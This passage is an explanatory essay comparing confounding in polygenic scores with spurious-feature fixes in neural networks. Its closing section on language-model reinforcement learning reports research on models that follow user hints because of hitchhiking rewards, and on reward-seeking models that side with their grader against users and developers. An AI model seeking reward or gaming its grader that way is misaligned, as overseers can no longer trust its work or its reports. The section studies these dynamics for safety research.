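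The choice of layer also matters, because Wang and Lu found that information about a background cue spreads to other locations partway through a network. Someone who intervened only at the cue's original location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the network did not use the background.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interventions require a list of features to change. One way to get such a list is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that tries to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. With a, f and φ standing for activations, feature strengths and feature directions as before, the autoencoder minimises:

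loss = |a − (f₁φ₁ + … + fₙφₙ)|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how badly the features reproduce the activations. The second penalises using many features, so each input is represented by only a few. The strengths cannot be negative, and the directions have length 1. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly to guess what it represents, and delete or strengthen the feature to see how the output changes.

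The penalty can itself lead an autoencoder to merge features that occur together. Suppose a network represents cows and grass as two directions at right angles, and a photograph of a cow in a field has a strength of 1 along each. An autoencoder could describe the photograph with two separate features, for a penalty of 2λ, or with one "cow in a field" feature that points halfway between them. The merged feature would rebuild the activations equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

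If cows and grass always appear together, the autoencoder will therefore tend to merge them into one feature, even though the network represents them separately. A developer who deleted that feature to remove the grass would also remove the cow. Adding photographs of empty fields and of cows on sand would make the autoencoder more likely to separate the two. As with fine-mapping, more data of the same kind would not help.

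The list of features also depends on the maximum length the developer sets, on λ and on the autoencoder's random seed. Two autoencoders can describe the same activations about equally well with different features, which is another case of underspecification. A feature's appearance on one list is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. It is much stronger evidence if intervening on the feature changes the output as expected.

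### What fine-mapping would need from a network

Geneticists can calculate posterior probabilities because every score draws on the same fixed list of candidates. Learned features come with no such list.

Developers could partly apply this approach to a trained network by freezing it and treating the features in its last layer as the candidates. They could then calculate a probability for each feature, report sets of features that they can't tell apart with the data, and use labelled examples from a second hospital to choose among the features in each set. The calculation would be much the same as for variants A and B.

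The probabilities from fine-mapping would be meaningful only if the right feature were among the candidates. If the network had merged signs of pneumonia with signs of an old scanner, the candidates would be mixtures of the two. Geneticists who haven't measured the causal variant can add more variants to the ones they already have, but a developer would probably have to retrain the network, which would produce a new list of candidates.

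## Retraining on cleaner or more varied data

Better data can sometimes correct bad weights. Researchers can keep the same variants or features and re-estimate their weights on data with less confounding. They can also start again with data from a wider range of people or sources, so that a correlation that misleads in one group or source is absent or reversed in another.

### New weights for variants already chosen

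Geneticists often take the variants from a large GWAS and re-estimate their effects in siblings. *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* tested this method on a simulated grid of local populations, with a trait whose average rose smoothly from one end of the grid to the other. Zaidi and Mathieson took the significant variants from a GWAS of 9,000 people, re-estimated their effects in 9,000 separate pairs of siblings, and scored another 9,000 people. The scores still correlated with the environment, but less than scores that used the original weights. When both the variants and the weights came from the sibling data, the scores did not correlate with the environment.

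The re-estimated weights were unbiased, so the remaining error came from the choice of variants. In a hypothetical example, 100 variants affect height, and each adds 0.1 cm per copy of its "tall" allele. For 50 of the variants, the tall allele is 10 percentage points more common in the north, and for the other 50 it is 10 points more common in the south, so the variants contribute equally to average height in both regions. Northerners are taller for other reasons. The GWAS therefore estimates effects of about 0.12 cm for the first 50 variants and 0.08 cm for the rest, and more of the first group pass the significance threshold, say 30 compared with 20 from the second.

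| Score | Northern advantage from the first kind of variant | Southern advantage from the second kind | Difference between north and south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen variants, GWAS weights | 0.72 cm | 0.32 cm | 0.40 cm |
| 50 chosen variants, sibling weights | 0.60 cm | 0.40 cm | 0.20 cm |
| All 100 variants, sibling weights | 1.00 cm | 1.00 cm | 0 |

Correct weights halve the false difference here. The rest remains because the list contains too many variants whose tall allele is more common in the north.

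Re-estimating the effects in a new sample of unrelated people reduced bias and improved accuracy about as much as re-estimating them in siblings did. Zaidi and Mathieson conclude that most of the benefit came from using a fresh sample. A variant often passes the threshold partly because chance exaggerated its effect, and any independent sample will correct that.

Scores built from the true causal variants had minimal bias, but nobody can build such scores with real data. The variant with the strongest association in a region tended to follow population structure more closely than the causal variant did, and fine-mapping helped only slightly. This is a reason to replace the list of variants as well as their weights when a GWAS is suspect, as the teams that rebuilt the height scores did.

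### Retraining a network's last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a similar fix for neural networks in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They argued that a network trained on confounded data often learns good features alongside spurious ones, but its last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight.

Their procedure starts with an ordinary trained network and freezes everything except the last layer. The developer then collects a small, balanced set of examples. For Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of land birds on land, land birds on water, water birds on land and water birds on water. The background does not predict the bird in this set, so a new last layer fitted to it is less likely to rely on the background. The researchers fitted the layer on several random balanced samples and averaged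 the weights.

Accuracy in the worst group rose from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds and from about 47% to 88% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare. The method also takes far less computation than training a whole network, because it fits only one layer.

Later tests support the claim that last-layer retraining improves accuracy, but not that it is "sufficient" for robustness to spurious correlations. In 2023, Phuong Quynh Le, Jörg Schlötterer and Christin Seifert tried the method on medical images and found that it could help the worst-performing group while leaving the network susceptible to these correlations. Wang and Lu likewise found that, on Waterbirds, the background kept about two-thirds of its original influence after retraining.

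One reason may be the same selection bias that affects the re-weighted polygenic scores. The original training chose the features, just as the original GWAS chose the variants. Suppose a patient's severity is s, the hospital's effect on the look of a scan is h, and the two are unrelated in the balanced data, each with a variance of 1. If training on confounded data produced one feature equal to s + h and another equal to h, the new last layer can subtract the second from the first and recover s exactly. But if training produced only the mixed feature, the best available prediction is:

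prediction = 0.5(s + h)

This prediction still changes with the hospital, even though it was fitted to perfectly balanced data. It also explains only half of the variation in severity.

Retraining the last layer has one advantage over the sibling method. It fits the weights on all the features together, so the weight on one feature can cancel unwanted information in another, whereas a sibling study usually estimates each variant's effect separately. This works only if the network has learned another feature that also carries the unwanted information.

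### Pooling data from several sources

Adding new sources can improve the features themselves. In the earlier diet example, an allele with no effect had a slope of 0.6 because both the allele and the better diet were more common in the south. In a second country with the same allele frequencies but the better diet in the north, the slope would be −0.6. If a GWAS draws equally on both countries and adjusts for the difference between them, the slopes cancel and the allele gets a weight of zero. If 90% of the participants come from the first country, the slope is still 0.48. Pooling therefore needs a lot of data from the second source, because the regression averages over the disagreement between sources.

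Data on educational attainment show some cancellation of this kind. The correlation between population effects and direct effects was 0.69 in combined cohorts, but Tan and colleagues found that it averaged only 0.547 within single cohorts. They suggest this is plausibly because confounding varies somewhat randomly from cohort to cohort, so part of it cancels when cohorts are combined.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. If confounding is unrelated to the direct effects, then its variance, relative to theirs, is:

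relative variance of confounding = 1/r² − 1

Here r is the correlation. The result is 2.3 for a typical cohort and 1.1 for the combined data, so pooling removed about half of the confounding. Pooling sixteen equally large cohorts with completely separate confounding would have removed 94% of it and raised the correlation to about 0.93. Real cohorts differ greatly in size, which limits the cancellation, but some of the remaining confounding is probably common to all of them. For example, parents influence their children's schooling in every country. Similarly, pooling 79 GWAS did not remove the north–south confounding from the GIANT height study.

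### Sharing information across ancestries

Pooling data across populations is harder when they differ in linkage disequilibrium. If most participants have European ancestry, the pooled weights will mostly suit Europeans. Using only the smaller population's data avoids this but makes the weights very noisy.

PRS-CSx, a method that Yunfeng Ruan and colleagues published in 2022, is a compromise between these options. It estimates separate effects for each population, using that population's own linkage disequilibrium, but shares information about which variants are likely to matter. Leaving out the correlations between variants, the weight for variant j in population k is roughly:

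weight = estimate × vⱼ / (vⱼ + standard error²)

The quantity vⱼ describes how large the variant's effects tend to be and is the same for every population. If vⱼ is small, the method treats a large estimate as mostly noise and shrinks it.

Suppose a GWAS of people with African ancestry estimates an effect of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02. If no other evidence suggests that the variant matters, vⱼ might be 0.0001, and the weight shrinks to 0.008. If a much larger European GWAS finds a clear effect at the same variant, vⱼ might rise to 0.0016, and the weight becomes 0.032. The European data justify shrinking the African-ancestry estimate less, but they don't replace it.

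The last step combines the scores from the different populations:

final score = a × European score + b × African-ancestry score

Researchers choose a and b by testing combinations in a small sample from the population where they will use the score.

Such methods need diverse data, and even very large studies still sample ancestries unevenly. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined GWAS of height in 5.4 million people, about a quarter of them of non-European ancestry. The 12,111 variants they identified explained about 40% of the variation in height in people of European ancestry, but only 10% to 20% in other groups.

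*Improving genetic risk prediction across diverse population by disentangling ancestry representations* (Gyawali, Le Guen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a neural network to predict Alzheimer's disease from several thousand variants. The network divides its internal representation into two parts. Training makes the first part more similar for people with the same ancestry label and less similar for people with different labels. It does the same for the second part, using disease status instead of ancestry. A simple model then predicts the disease from the second part, and the final prediction is a weighted average of this prediction and a standard one from the raw variants.

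Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random person with the disease above a random person without it. For people of mixed ancestry, the new method scored highest in both datasets, with 0.616 in a collection of Alzheimer's patients and controls and 0.669 in the UK Biobank, where people counted as having the disease if a close relative had it. Among Europeans, a simple linear model trained only on Europeans did slightly better than the new method.

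It is hard to know how much of the gain came from separating out ancestry, because the network trained on everyone while most of its competitors trained on a single ancestry group. The main comparison did not include an ordinary network trained on the pooled data. Averaging with raw variants also puts ancestry information back into the final prediction. The one competitor trained on everyone was an adversarial network designed to remove ancestry from its features. It did best for South Asians in the UK Biobank, but Gyawali and colleagues report that it generalised poorly otherwise.

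Li and Cui published a method in November 2026 that replaces ancestry groups with a continuum. It is not a polygenic score, but it involves the same choice between a few similar patients and many dissimilar ones. The version that did best in the earlier comparison starts with the 100 genetically closest patients. It then links all the patients with the same outcome into a tree, connecting those with similar molecular data, and adds anyone directly linked to one of the 100.

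Averaged over the 18 tasks, the method raised the chance of ranking two patients correctly by a little under 0.02 compared with using only patients of African ancestry. Individual tasks ranged from a gain of 0.15 to a loss of 0.07. Li and Cui also compared the method with three conventional methods trained on a single ancestry group. It had the highest median result in 11 of the 18 tasks, and its accuracy fell more slowly with genetic distance than that of one of the three. The results are promising for patients who fit no group well, but the benefit depends on the task.

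### Training for invariance or for the worst group

Machine-learning researchers have also changed what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training on pooled data minimises the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence. Worst-group training, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed for large networks in 2019, minimises this instead:

loss = the largest of the groups' average errors

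One network might have error rates of 2% in a group that makes up 95% of the data and 40% in the remaining 5%, while another has error rates of 5% and 10%. Ordinary training favors the first because its average error is lower (3.9% against 5.25%), whereas worst-group training favors the second because its highest group error is lower (10% against 40%).

Large networks can fit every training example, which brings the training error to zero in all groups and leaves worst-group training with nothing to improve. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a water bird on land, and a network can memorise them. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group training helped much more when they also used strong penalties on the weights or stopped training early. The method also needs group labels, so somebody must already suspect which feature is spurious.

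Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, needs labels only for data sources. It looks for features whose best weights are the same in every source. The practical version minimises:

loss = Σ (errorₖ + λgₖ²)

The sum runs over the sources, and gₖ measures how quickly the error in source k would change if we scaled all the network's outputs slightly up or down. gₖ is zero only when the current scale is the best for that source.

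In their earlier chain, x₁ causes y and y causes x₂. The best slope for predicting y from x₂ is 0.95 in one source and 0.98 in the other, so a compromise of 0.97 is slightly too high for the first and too low for the second. The sum of the gₖ² terms is then 0.78. Predicting from x₁ needs a slope of 1 in both sources, so its penalty is zero, but its total error is 30, compared with 1.9 for x₂. The objective is therefore lower for x₁ than for x₂ only if λ is above about 36. When a misleading feature predicts well and the sources differ only slightly, the method needs a very large λ to reject it, and noise in the estimates could easily hide the difference between sources.

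Invariant training works when the training sources differ clearly. In a test by Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour of a handwritten digit agreed with its label 90% of the time in one training source, 80% in another, and 10% in the test data. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so no method that ignored colour could exceed 75% accuracy. On the test data, ordinary training reached 17% accuracy and invariant training reached 67%. Grunenwald and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they built shortcuts into text.

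Results on more ordinary data have been much weaker. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods on seven image benchmarks, giving each the same opportunity for tuning. None beat ordinary training on pooled data by more than one percentage point on average. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed the same year that invariant risk minimisation can fail, even in simple linear settings, unless there are more data sources than misleading features. A real network trained on data from five hospitals could have thousands of such features.

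The benchmark result may be too pessimistic, since Salaudeen and colleagues argue that most popular benchmarks cannot reveal the benefit of removing spurious features. Still, as of late 2026, the clearest gains from invariant training involve shortcuts that researchers built into the data and then reversed. A developer who has several data sources but doesn't suspect a particular spurious feature has good reason to start with ordinary training on the pooled data. Worst-group training, or retraining the last layer on balanced data, becomes more attractive once someone has identified the groups.

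### Choosing which data to collect

If variety helps, developers need to decide how much data to get from each source. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, show that collecting equal numbers of examples from every group, or numbers in proportion to population, can waste money. These rules may seem fair, but they ignore what each example costs and how much it helps other groups.

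Their illustration is a network that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000. An image costs 2 to label in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Performance in country 1 is:

performance = √(n₁ + 0.3n₂ + 0.3n₃ + 0.3n₄)

Each n is the number of images from a country, so a foreign image counts 30% as much as a local one. The formulas for the other countries are similar, except that a local image in country 2 counts half as much as a local image elsewhere.

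| Rule | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The best average comes from buying 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the others. Compared with buying equal numbers from each country, this improves results for country 2, even though the network trains on no images from it, but worsens them for country 3. Whether that is acceptable depends on the developer's values, which the method can reflect by giving some countries more weight in the average.

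Developers don't know these formulas in advance. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues therefore propose buying data in stages, estimating from each stage how quickly performance is improving, and adjusting the next purchase. In simulations of polygenic scores for people of European and African descent, this approach did better than several common rules, including equal and proportional sampling.

However, the calculation can mislead developers if they measure performance on held-out data from the same sources. A shortcut will then look like a real improvement, and developers may collect more of the data that produced it. To remove a suspected shortcut, they should look for a source where the cue has a different relationship to the outcome. For the pneumonia network, a few thousand scans from a hospital where the metal token was unrelated to illness could help more than many times as many from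 the original two hospitals.

### Flaws that every source shares

Adding more data sources cannot correct a misleading correlation that is the same in all of them. If doctors at every hospital draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a network trained on data from a hundred hospitals will learn to use the ink as readily as one trained on data from two. Invariant training would not help either, because it keeps features that predict the diagnosis consistently across sources, as the ink does.

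This problem has become important for language models, many of which now go through reinforcement learning. A model produces several answers to a task, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes what happens to traits that nobody meant to reward. It is the Price equation:

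change in average trait = covariance(ω, s) + average(ωΔs)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term covers changes in how a given answer scores on the trait. It is zero for traits that depend only on the answer itself.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and 70% of those are right, compared with 30% of the other answers. A training step then makes every right answer 1.1 times as likely and every wrong one 0.9 times as likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 0.35 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 52%, although the reward depended only on being right, and such changes add up over many steps.

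Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. A larger model that was already good at arithmetic would have less to gain from the suggestions, so the effect might be weaker.

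Adding tasks without hints, or with mostly wrong ones, should weaken this habit. But every reinforcement learning task has a grader that gives out the reward. A model that works out what the grader rewards and produces it can do well on every task, including those where the grader makes mistakes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward.

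A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Compare reward-seeking with a habit that works on only one of K equally common tasks. If training lasts T steps, then:

ln(final odds) = ln(starting odds) + T(r − h/K)

The odds compare reward-seeking with the habit. Each step strengthens reward-seeking by r, but strengthens the habit by h only if the step uses the habit's own task. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times less common than the habit, r is 0.02, h is 0.1, and training lasts T = 1,000 steps. With 5 tasks, the odds stay at 1 to 10,000. With 10 tasks, they end at about 2 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking, and with 20 tasks, at over 300 to 1. Adding tasks weakens habits that work on only one task, as intended, so reward-seeking becomes more common relative to them.

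*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, no matter how rare it was at the start.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training. To test the prediction directly, researchers could train copies of one model on few or many kinds of task, with the same amount of computation, and compare how often they side with the grader.
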